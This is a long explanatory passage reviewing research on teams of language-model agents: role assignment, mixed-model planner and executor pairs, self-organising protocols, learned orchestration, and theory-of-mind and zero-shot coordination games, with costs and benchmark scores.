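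Suppose a team of two cheap agents costs 2 cents per task and gets 40% right, and a team of two expensive ones costs 10 cents and gets 60% right. Using the cheap team for half the tasks and the expensive team for the other half would cost 6 cents per task on average and get 50% right. A team that pairs a cheap agent with an expensive one and costs 6 cents per task therefore has to score above 50% to show that mixing them helps.

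On software repairs, GPT-5.4 as planner with MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points above this baseline. With their roles swapped, the two models scored 8 points below it. Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 scored 36 points below it. On questions about financial documents, where the four models were about equally good, mixing them made little difference.

Jiang and colleagues also measured which role limits a team. On the financial questions, they tried every combination of a small and a large version of Qwen3.5 across the roles.

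| | Small executor | Large executor |
|---|---|---|
| Small planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Large planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

Upgrading the executor adds 31.3 points of accuracy if the planner is small and 37.3 if it is large, an average of 34.3. Upgrading the planner lowers accuracy by 8.7 points if the executor is small and 2.7 if it is large, an average of 5.7. These averages, taken over the possible orders of upgrading, are Shapley values. On these questions, money spent on a better planner would be wasted. On a benchmark of medical records, however, a better planner added 29.0 points and a better executor added 3.0.

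The clearest comparison between a mixed team and copies of one model comes from a test of general tool use with three roles, in which a verifier checks the planner's plan before the executor starts. Teams of three copies of one model scored between 68.7% and 72.4%, depending on the model. A team with GLM-5.1 as planner, GPT-5.4 as verifier and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 83.8%. It cost $0.039 per task, compared with $0.126 for three copies of GPT-5.4.

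Most of that gain does not require a third agent. GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 scored 80.4% without a verifier. Adding GLM-5.1, a weaker planner, to check GPT-5.4's plans lowered the score to 75.3%. In these tests, a verifier helped most when it was a better planner than the agent whose plans it checked.

Picking the best of many combinations after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate how good that combination is. In TeamBench, the best mixed team, with a Google planner and Anthropic models in the other two roles, passed 26.7% of runs for about $21, while an all-Anthropic team passed 22.7% for about $40. The difference in accuracy is three runs out of 75, and the ranking of teams changed greatly when Kim and colleagues repeated the test, so the mixed team's lower cost is a more dependable advantage than its higher pass rate.

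### When fixed roles earn their cost

On the mathematics problems, Gemma 4's team with roles made 6.76 model calls per problem and got 84.6% right. A single Gemma 4 agent made 3.16 calls and got 86.9% right. With gpt-oss, the team was 1.3 points ahead, which could be due to chance. The single-agent results come from earlier runs, where the agents consulted the evaluator more often, so some of the single Gemma 4 agent's advantage may again come from feedback, but the extra calls still did very little to improve accuracy.

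Labels alone seldom justify that overhead. When Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Minds*, told a single model that it was a mathematician, a doctor or one of five other characters, its average accuracy rose by less than one point for both models they tested. A role is more likely to be worthwhile if its agent differs from the others in a way that affects the work.

The evidence for separate roles is strongest when each role uses a different model and someone has tested which model suits which role. Training models for their roles can produce a difference in skill, but the matched test by Liu and colleagues gives only weak evidence that such training improves the answers.

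Giving agents different access is worthwhile for reasons other than accuracy. If the bus report draws on complaints that contain passengers' names, one agent could read the complaints and pass on only the totals. File permissions would keep the names from the other agents, but the writer might also miss a detail it needs. Different access is also worthwhile when an approval has to be independent of the people or agents who did the work.

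If three copies of one model are called researcher, writer and editor but have the same tools and documents, the editor's right to hold back a draft may be the part of their roles most likely to affect the report they produce.

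## Letting agents choose their own roles

MetaGPT's designers wrote its five roles in advance, and ExRole's agents learned theirs from past runs. A designer can also fix only the procedure and leave the roles open. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared several such procedures and concluded that agents do best when their order is fixed and each one picks its own role. Dochkina calls assigning roles in advance an "anti-pattern", a programmers' term for a common practice that does more harm than good.

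### One task under four protocols

One of the tasks is to plan a company's move to "zero-trust" security, in which users and devices must prove their identity even inside the company's network. Suppose eight agents work on this task, and the plan needs an inventory of existing systems, new access rules, a schedule and a legal check.

A coordinator agent reads the task and gives each of the other agents a role. Those agents then work at the same time, so the one writing the schedule cannot see the inventory.

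In the sequential protocol, the agents act one at a time in a fixed order. The first might draw up the inventory. The second reads it and picks another job, such as writing the access rules, and the third reads both. An agent that sees nothing useful left to do can abstain.

In the broadcast protocol, all eight agents first announce what they intend to do. If three of them plan to work on the inventory, two can switch in the second round, but both might switch to the schedule.

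In the shared protocol, each agent sees only a record of who had which role in earlier tasks. All eight choose at once, so several may draw up the same inventory.

| Protocol | What an agent sees before it starts | Model calls for 8 agents | Score in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The role it was given | 9 | 0.640 |
| Sequential | The finished work of all earlier agents | 8 | 0.724 |
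| Broadcast | The others' intentions | 16 | 0.510 |
| Shared | Roles from past tasks | 8 | 0.503 |

A language model gave each solution one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The score is the total divided by 16, so the worst possible score is 0.25. The sequential teams averaged 11.6 points out of 16, the coordinator's teams 10.2 and the shared teams 8.0.

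The pilot used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, on levels 3 and 4, the hardest of four task levels. Level 3 tasks, such as the zero-trust plan, involve several fields of expertise and steps that depend on earlier ones. Level 4 tasks add conflicting interests and missing information, for example when a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief disagree over resources.

Dochkina later repeated the main comparison on level 3 with stronger models and teams of 16. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential protocol scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767. The gap was similar for DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 and 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 and 0.713). On level 4, the sequential teams scored only 0.579 to 0.629, and Dochkina gives no coordinator scores for that level.

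These comparisons are a small part of the experiment, which mostly tested other things, such as the effect of team size. Its three series total 20,810 runs, although the figure in the abstract is 25,000, and cover eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents.

### Invented roles and idle agents

Agents that could choose their roles seldom kept them. Over ten tasks, 16 Claude agents used 115 different role names, and in the larger experiments teams of eight used 5,006. Because these figures count names, a "security architect" and a "zero-trust architect" would presumably count as two roles even if they did the same work.

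Claude agents abstained 8.6% of the time. The largest teams had 256 agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, and about 45% of those agents were idle. These teams cost 4.6 times as much as teams of 64 and scored 0.967 on the simplest level of task, compared with 0.964 for the smaller teams. Abstention limited the waste from having too many agents, but a smaller team would have avoided more of it.

### Free choice or better information?

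The sequential protocol differs from the coordinator in two ways. Agents choose their own roles, and they read finished work before they start. Arranging the pilot scores by these two differences shows which combinations Dochkina tested.

| | Agents work at the same time | Agents work in turn and read finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Roles assigned | 0.640 | Not tested |
| Roles chosen by the agents | 0.510 or 0.503 | 0.724 |

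When agents worked at the same time, letting them choose their roles lowered the score by about 0.13. When they chose their roles, working in turn raised it by about 0.21. The experiment didn't test assigned roles with a fixed order, so it can't show that free choice of role contributed anything. The two effects probably don't simply add up, because assigning roles and letting agents see finished work both prevent duplication. If they did, the untested combination would score about 0.85, well above the protocol that Dochkina recommends.

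Dochkina's explanation is mostly about information. Intentions may change, past roles may not suit the current task, and a coordinator's plan may be poor, whereas finished work shows what the team still lacks. This is a good reason to let agents read each other's work, but it applies equally to agents with assigned roles. If an agent assigned to write the schedule could first read the inventory and see that the payroll system cannot support the new logins, it could put that system last.

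A smaller test comes closer to isolating the effect of choosing roles. Eight Claude agents scored 0.594 when they organised themselves freely and 0.574 with fixed roles. The 0.02 difference is about a third of a point out of 16, and less than a fifth of the sequential protocol's lead over the coordinator with the same model.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, provide separate evidence that sharing information can improve results without any change in roles. They assigned no roles and compared groups of agents that shared a directory of files with groups that worked independently. On a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a communicating team solved as many puzzles as a group of independent agents four times its size. Four communicating agents also wrote a program for recognising handwritten digits that took up 1,957 bytes, while the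 best of four independent attempts needed 3,160. However, independent agents could do better when computation was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress.

### The claimed capability threshold

Dochkina also argues that only strong models benefit from organising themselves, and that weaker ones need fixed roles. In the test where Claude scored 0.02 higher when agents chose their own roles, GLM-5 scored 0.055 lower, at 0.519 compared with 0.574 for fixed roles. Dochkina gives neither the number of runs nor a significance test for these four scores, and two models are too few to show how strong a model must be to benefit.

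Other results in the same paper don't fit the claim. GLM-5's agents also chose their own roles in the sequential protocol, where they beat the coordinator by 0.087. Dochkina counts GLM-5 among the strong models in that comparison. GPT-4.1-mini, the small model in the pilot, gained 13% from the sequential protocol, almost the same as Claude's 14%.

Claude scored 0.689 in an experiment with fixed roles and 0.875 under the sequential protocol, which Dochkina takes as a sign that freedom to choose roles especially helps strong models. But DeepSeek's score fell from 0.978 to 0.829. The experiments differed in team size and probably in task difficulty, so we can infer little about roles from either change.

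The figures on abstention are also unclear. GLM-5's agents abstained only 0.8% of the time. Dochkina interprets this as a lack of self-assessment, but later says that weak models abstain too often.

Dochkina acknowledges several limits. All the tasks are synthetic. The language model judges may favour long answers, and nobody has checked their scores against human ones. The judge changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 between series, so scores from different series are not comparable. Some models hit usage limits and completed fewer tasks, which may have biased the sample. Dochkina also ran many statistical tests without formally correcting for their number, though the main differences are large enough to remain significant after such a correction.

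The sequential protocol is slow, too. If each agent needs two minutes, 16 agents working in turn take 32 minutes, while a coordinator and a team working in parallel take about four. Dochkina suggests having agents work in batches, with each batch reading everything the earlier ones produced. Batches of four would cut the 32 minutes to eight, but the paper has no results for this version.

Dochkina tested adaptability by removing agents from teams of 32, or replacing the model behind a quarter of the agents, and found that quality recovered within one step. The design also included sudden changes in regulations and priorities, but the paper reports no results for them. These would have been a better test of free roles because they change what the team needs to do.

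### When the best structure depends on the task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether any one way of organising agents works best across different tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in which agents worked independently, under a coordinator, through discussion as equals, or under a coordinator with some direct discussion. The paper's revised version covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks.

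The table gives the average share of tasks completed on five of the benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft is harder to divide because it takes a few steps that have to happen in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

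The limit on turns also made crafting harder for teams. Kim and colleagues gave every system the same maximum total number of turns, so each member of a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone. This makes the comparison fair in terms of resources, but a team with more turns might have lost less performance.

These experiments did not test free choice of role, but they show why Dochkina's ranking may not hold for other kinds of work. The coordinator beat the team of equals on financial analysis and software repair but lost to it on the other three tasks.

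Kim and colleagues used these results to build a formula for predicting how well a team will do. They found that adding agents tends to stop improving results once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. Office work is an exception, because a single agent completed 63% of the tasks and the team of equals still did better.

The formula explained about 37% of the variation in performance on combinations left out of the fitting. A much simpler version, using little more than the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%, so the measurements of coordination added almost nothing. An earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which covered four benchmarks and 180 combinations, reported 51%.

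The formula was better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It picked the best structure for 87% of the omitted combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, described the earlier result as 87% of "unseen tasks". In the revised test, however, the omitted combinations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the formula is likely to be less accurate on an entirely new kind of task.

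Lattimer and colleagues found that ten agents did better as one group on some tasks and as separate teams on others. They also found that agents who shared their work freely on research-level mathematics tended to settle too early on one line of reasoning. The researchers therefore designed a team that works in phases, looking for alternative approaches and having several agents check each promising answer.

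They tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in the ArXivMath collection. Independent agents solved eight problems (35%), an ordinary team of four solved 13 (57%), and the phased team solved 18 (78%). The sample is small, but the phased team's improvement over the ordinary team suggests that rules about when to explore and when to check can help a team a lot.

Dochkina's sequential protocol could have the same weakness. If the first agent bases the security plan on a wrong assumption, every later agent will read that plan before choosing what to do. If a rule had the first three agents draft separate plans, the fourth could compare them.

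### Changing the structure during the work

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed Dochkina's arrangement in *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration*. In their system, MACA, agents have fixed roles, such as solver and checker, and a trained controller decides during the work which agent acts next.

1. Before work begins, MACA compares the task and the available budget with a description of each agent, and drops agents that seem irrelevant.
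2. It estimates how useful it would be for each agent to hand over to each of the others, using patterns from past runs that ended in a correct answer. It multiplies this estimate by the receiving agent's relevance. If passing work from the solver to the checker scores 0.8 and the checker's relevance is 0.5, the link scores 0.4.
3. During the work, the controller looks at the task, what the agents have done so far and the remaining budget. It then picks the next agent or stops. Its training rewarded correct answers and penalised both long runs and departures from the links set up in step 2.

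With Llama 3.1 8B, MACA averaged 68.6% on six benchmarks of programming, general questions and mathematics. A majority vote among five answers from a single agent averaged 59.4% and used only about 14% fewer tokens. Unlike the vote, MACA needed training.

Li and colleagues report that MACA scored an average of 8.4 points higher than three other adaptive teams. This average includes one team that scored 44% on a set of science questions where every other method scored above 80%. The best of the three, Puppeteer, averaged 66.5%, about two points below MACA. MACA's clearer advantage over Puppeteer was that it used roughly half as many tokens.

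Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system on two of the benchmarks.

| Version | Science questions | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% | 50.3% |
| Without the trained controller | 85.5% | 48.0% |
| Without the structure set up before work begins | 72.4% | 36.8% |

Most of the accuracy therefore came from adapting the structure to each task beforehand. Choosing agents step by step added about two points and saved some tokens. When the controller could call any agent in any order, the team scored lower on the science questions than the same model answering alone (83.1%).

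MACA adapts to its task without giving its agents much autonomy. The controller decides which agents act and when to stop, and people wrote the roles. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from the careful choice of agents. They also tested MACA only on benchmarks with clear right answers, which gave the controller a clean signal to learn from.

Other systems also learn how to assign roles. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) describes teams that learn strategies for dividing roles, ordering the phases of a discussion and passing on information. The teams averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks. Their strongest member averaged 48.8% alone, and 58.7% when it used as much computation as the team. Gains were largest where teams could recognise correct reasoning once it appeared. Because the strategies change roles, phases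 and information sharing together, the result does not show how much the roles contributed.

In commercial products, a lead agent decides which roles are needed and creates helpers as it goes, much as Cursor's planners did. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared such teams with single agents on a programming benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons.

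Tao Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, found a much larger difference on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools. A system that built its workflow as it went scored 66.7%, more than 20 points above a fixed team called Jarvis. But Lin ran this test separately from the paper's controlled comparisons, so the gap may come from other differences between the two systems.

### A fixed rule with free roles

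Dochkina's results show that when agents choose their own roles, a rule about who goes first can make a large difference. The rule lets each agent see what the others have done before it decides what to contribute. A similar rule worked in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), where several people's agents placed a group order together. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again.

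The evidence that chosen roles work better than assigned ones is much weaker. Three agents writing the bus report could take turns and read the draft before adding to it, whether or not they had roles. If the transport office already knows that it needs research, writing and a check of the figures, assigning those jobs makes the team less likely to skip the check. Free choice should be more useful when the agents discover halfway through that the report also needs a legal opinion, but Dochkina's published results do not cover a task that changes like this.

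## Agents that model their partners in cooperative games

Agents in Dochkina's sequential protocol could read their teammates' finished work before choosing what to do. Agents that act at the same time have to predict what the others will do, and shared-goal coordination depends on these predictions. Researchers mostly study this coordination in small games, where they can give every agent the same reward and control what each one sees.

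### Choosing an action from beliefs

Suppose two agents have to search two rooms, A and B. The team earns 10 points if they search different rooms and nothing if they both search the same one. Each agent sees only part of the situation, so it can't be sure where its partner is going. It can still work out the expected team reward of each action a that it might take:

expected reward of a = Σ P(s, b | h) × Q(s, a, b)

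Here h is everything the agent has seen so far, s is a possible state of the world, and b is a possible action by the partner. Q is the team's expected reward if the agents take actions a and b in state s. The sum covers every combination of s and b, and the agent picks the action a with the highest total.

The hard part is the probability P. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be heading for A or B. It steps left 90% of the time if it is bound for A, and 20% of the time if it is bound for B. The agent sees it step left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is bound for A is now

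(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

Searching B therefore earns 8.2 points on average and searching A 1.8, whereas both averaged 5 before the step. The agent could also wait to see a second step. If each step depends only on the destination, waiting raises the expected reward to 8.8, so it is better than searching B immediately only if the delay reduces the team's reward by less than about 0.6 points.

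Inferring a partner's destination from its steps is a simple use of theory of mind, which covers beliefs as well as intentions. Beliefs matter because they can be false. If a partner wrongly thinks someone has already searched room A, it will go to room B, and an agent that considers only the facts and not the partner's beliefs will mispredict the move. First-order theory of mind concerns what a partner believes about the world, while second-order concerns what the partner believes about the agent's own beliefs, as in "Bravo thinks that I know what is in room A".

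### Why a common goal is not enough

The update worked because the partner moved first. If two identical agents instead start from the same spot at the same moment, and room A is slightly nearer, both choose it. If each expects the other to choose A, both choose B. The team would do equally well with either agent in room A and the other in room B, so the shared goal doesn't determine which agent should go where. The three bus-report agents could fail in the same way if they all noticed that nobody was working on the route map and all started on it.

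*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with pairs of agents based on Llama 3.3 70B. In each of 15 rounds, both agents chose A or B without communicating. They earned 5 points each if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same, for a maximum of 75 points each. Each agent saw its partner's previous choice, and every run started with both agents making the same choice.

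The agents differed in how deeply they reasoned about each other. An agent at depth 0 treats its partner as part of the environment. An agent at depth 1 assumes its partner is at depth 0, and an agent at depth 2 assumes its partner is at depth 1.

| Depth | Expects the partner to choose | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A again | B |
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | A | B |

Two agents at depth 0 keep switching at the same time for the rest of the game, while two at depth 1 each wait for the other to switch. Every pair at the same depth scored 0, as did pairs of depths 0 and 2, but pairs one level apart scored 75 in every run. Deeper reasoning was therefore not an advantage in itself.

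The pattern was similar in tasks that look more like work. In a simple grid game with a limit of 30 steps, two agents had to pass each other. Pairs one level apart needed about 6 steps, and the other pairs took 23 to 30. In a cooking game with a limit of 100 steps, pairs one level apart took 44 to 51 steps, and the others took at least 83.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that adapts to its partner. It predicts the partner's next move at all three depths, tracks which depth has been most accurate so far, and responds to that depth's prediction. It scored at least 70 with every fixed-depth partner. But two copies of it scored 0 when each always used its most accurate depth, presumably because they made the same adjustments at the same time. When each copy instead picked a depth at random, favouring the more accurate ones, the pair averaged 68.

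Randomness can lead identical agents to make different choices, as can a rule such as "the agent with the lower number takes A". The problem also shrinks when there are more ways to succeed. When there were three options and the language model's choices varied more, most of the pairs that had scored 0 averaged more than 50 points, though some well-matched pairs did worse than before.

### Three agents and five bombs

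*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of partner modelling in which three agents could talk to each other as they tried to defuse five bombs hidden in five connected rooms. Defusing a bomb means cutting one, two or three coloured wires in the right order. Alpha has red and green cutters, Bravo has green and blue, and Charlie has blue and red, so no agent alone can defuse a bomb that needs all three colours. The team has 30 rounds and earns 10 points for each wire on a defused bomb, up to a total of 90.

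In each round, an agent can move to an adjacent room, inspect a bomb or cut a wire. It sees what is in its own room and where its teammates are, but not what they find or do. It can report its own findings and actions in a message, which its teammates read in the next round. Nobody assigns roles or divides up the rooms.

The language models' input was limited to 4,096 tokens, so it included only the rules and the last two rounds. Li and colleagues therefore had the agents in some teams keep a written belief state and update it after each observation. It listed the rooms and their connections, the teammates' locations and tools, and the known details of each bomb. When Alpha inspected the first bomb, for example, it changed the entry for the wire sequence from "unknown" to "red".

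The researchers compared these teams with conventional agents that had learned the game through 45 million steps of trial and error, and with a conventional central planner that had complete information and directed all three agents. The table gives averages over three trials for each team of language models.

| Team | Score | Rounds needed | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 30 (unfinished) | 62.5% |
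| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with written beliefs | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Trained agents | 90 | 11.0 | – |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | – |

Without any practice, GPT-4 agents that kept written beliefs performed nearly as well as the trained agents. One agent, Alpha, took the lead and gave the others tasks, although nobody had prompted it to or designed a leader role. The planner was still twice as fast, which roughly indicates how much the team lost by having incomplete information and no central direction.

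The researchers also tested theory of mind directly. After an action, they asked the agent whether a teammate knew the result (a first-order question), and sometimes whether the teammate knew that the agent knew it (a second-order question). Human annotators judged the answers. GPT-4 answered 60.0% of the first-order questions correctly without written beliefs and 80.1% with them. On second-order questions, it answered 64.3% correctly without written beliefs and 69.4% with them, while GPT-3.5 answered only 11.6% correctly.

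The experiment can't show that the team became faster because its agents understood each other better. The belief state described the world and contained no entries for what the teammates believed. Li and colleagues suggested adding such entries in later work. A written record would help agents that forget everything older than two rounds, even if they ignored their teammates.

The planning errors also suggest that memory was a large part of the problem. Agents tried to walk to rooms that were not adjacent or to use cutters they did not have, although the prompt contained this information. According to the researchers, the models overlooked it because it was far from the question at the end. Agents also searched for bombs that the team had already defused, or announced a wire sequence without having inspected the bomb. The written beliefs halved the share of invalid actions, but this doesn't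 fully explain the gain in speed, because valid actions per agent also fell by about half, from roughly 20 to 11.

Messages could spread an error to the whole team. In one case, Alpha announced that it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach from where it was. Charlie might then have believed that Alpha knew what was in Room 8. When the researchers asked Alpha about this, it overlooked that it had never arrived.

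These results are for models from March 2023, and current models can track a game of this length without a written summary. The experiment is still useful, mainly because it separates a model's ability to track the situation from its ability to track what a partner knows.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, varied the agents' instruction to think about others while keeping the task the same. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden number. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group.

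Ten agents face the symmetry problem when their guesses must add up to a hidden number. Suppose the number is 173. If all the agents guess 17, the total is 170, which is too low, and if they all guess 18, it is 180, which is too high. They can go back and forth between these totals forever. To succeed, they have to make different guesses from one another, for example with seven guessing 17 and three guessing 18.

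Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions:

- In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and told agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- In the third condition, agents had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

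All three prompts included the midpoint strategy, and the third called thinking about others "a secondary approach". Comparing the third condition with the second isolates the effect of that instruction, whereas the third differs from the plain condition in two ways.

### Measuring coordination without messages

The agents exchanged no messages, so Riedl had to look for coordination in the guesses themselves. One test asked whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or adjusted at a different pace. Other tests used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For three agents, the measure was

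I₃ = I((X₁, X₂, X₃); V′)

where X₁, X₂ and X₃ show how far each agent's guess lies from an equal share of the hidden number, and V′ is the error of the whole group in the next round. A high value means that these agents' behaviour is closely tied to how near the group comes to its target. To find out what chance would produce, Riedl shuffled the order of the rounds and calculated the same measure again.

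Another measure was synergy, the information that two agents provide together but neither provides alone. For example, if a lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is up and off otherwise, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it.

Personas made the agents' behaviour more distinct, and the instruction to think about others made it more distinct still. I₃, which measures how much three agents' guesses together predict about the group's next error, was clearly above chance only in the condition with this instruction. In the other two conditions, the guesses predicted no more than shuffled data did. With the instruction, adding a third agent to the most informative pair added almost nothing to the prediction, so the coordination there consisted mainly of agents aligning with the same group feedback.

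The results on synergy are less consistent. On the main measure, 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups showed significant synergy between pairs of agents, but only 18% of the groups told to think about others did. On a stricter version, which subtracted what agents would do by following the midpoint strategy alone, only the condition with instructions to think about others passed. The evidence that thinking about others creates synergy therefore depends on the measure.

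None of this made GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful at finding the number. Riedl estimated that the third condition improved success by about 3 percentage points indirectly, through synergy, but the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. Four other models, with 100 groups per condition, had the following success rates.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
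|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

For Gemini and Qwen3, personas alone produced a gain that is hard to attribute to chance, and thinking about others added no further gain. Giving each agent a different persona may help simply because it makes identical models behave differently. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, neither the particular personas in a group nor how varied they were made a detectable difference.

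### Partners who have never met

Agents from different companies may have to work together without any earlier contact, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. The developers can agree beforehand on general principles, but not on how to play a particular game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested such coordination in nine small games, each built around one difficulty.

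In the game Cat & Dog, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a lamp on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses 5 points, or end the game for 1 point. A correct guess by Bob earns the team 10 points, and a wrong one loses 10. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

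The lamp would be a perfect signal if both players knew what it meant, but "on" could mean cat or dog. If Alice believes with probability q that Bob will read the lamp as she intends, and that he will guess, signalling is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points. Signalling is therefore better only if q is above 0.75. With a stranger and two equally good conventions, q is 0.5 and signalling is worth nothing on average.

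Many agents signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called it a "natural convention" that "on" means dog. Each agent had invented a convention and assumed its partner shared it.

Telling agents that their partner was an identical copy did not help. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information. With it, the model did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the lamp regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not infer the animal from the lamp.

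Newer and more capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11% of cases. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. More reasoning lowered the average score of the smaller GPT-5 mini from 3.2 to 0.9. Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models imagined a shared convention more often when they reasoned longer.

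### The pull of names

Names gave the agents a way to coordinate that the rewards did not. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, or translated the game into German, several models changed their behaviour, although the rewards stayed the same. Some agents matched the animals and lamp positions in alphabetical order. This method is unreliable across languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

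Names can also help agents coordinate. In another experiment, the researchers had each model write a program that played both parts, then paired programs by different models. In a card game with two equally good conventions, nearly all the programs matched the letters and numbers in their usual order. They averaged 9.5 points out of 10, while the safe option would have earned 8. In the original version of the game, only the opposite matching could earn 10 points every time. Some programs followed the rewards and others followed the usual order, and the average fell to 6.5.

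In a simpler test, each partner chose between a lever with a slightly higher reward and one marked with a big red arrow. Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward. Either lever would have worked if both partners had chosen it.

### Written principles for strangers

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same short statement of coordination principles. The agents had to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, which they could recognise by asking whether an equivalent convention would work just as well. They also had to avoid dividing roles in a way that two interchangeable players could just as easily reverse.

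In Cat & Dog, the principles worked almost perfectly. The researchers paired four models in all 16 possible ways and ran five games per pairing. Without the principles, the pairings averaged 3.3 points, and some lost points overall. With the principles, every pairing earned exactly 5 because Alice always removed the wall. Showing the agents examples of good coordination from other games was less reliable, with a score of about 4.3.

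The same principles hurt performance in a ten-round version, where partners had time to establish a convention and then use it. The table gives average scores for two copies of the same model.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog, one round | −0.75 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Similar game, ten rounds | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |

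With the principles, the agents took the safe 5 points in every round, although once both partners have seen an arbitrary convention work, they have a reason to repeat it. In a third game, two agents had to cross a bridge that collapsed if both stayed on it too long. The principles prevented damaging collapses for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its share of failed runs rose from 14% to 30% because agents got stuck waiting for each other to go first.

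The principles are rules, but unlike a lock or a speaking order, they restrict the reasons an agent may act on and leave the choice of action to the agent. An agent can break them because they exist only in the prompt. Their success in Cat & Dog suggests that strangers with a common goal may still need to agree on something in advance, and the ten-round game shows that the agreement must allow for what partners later learn about each other.

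### The price of predicting a partner

Planning for every possibility quickly becomes too much to compute. Suppose an agent receives one of two signals in each round and then chooses between two actions. A complete plan must cover every sequence of signals. Over three rounds there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible plans. Over five rounds there are 62 sequences and about 4.6 billion billion plans, and the best one depends on which plan the partner follows. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* that solving the general form of this problem exactly is NEXP-hard, which means no method can solve all large cases in a practical amount of time.

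Language model agents avoid this calculation by reasoning in words about a few likely cases, but they can also get stuck. In the number game, Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles. An agent that had learned that 8 was too low and 9 too high would reread the instructions, looking for a whole number in between, when the other agents had changed their guesses. Some agents considered this possibility but could not tell what the others would do next. Riedl made the runs more reliable by adding a rule to the prompt that an agent that reconsidered its guess more than once had to repeat its last guess.

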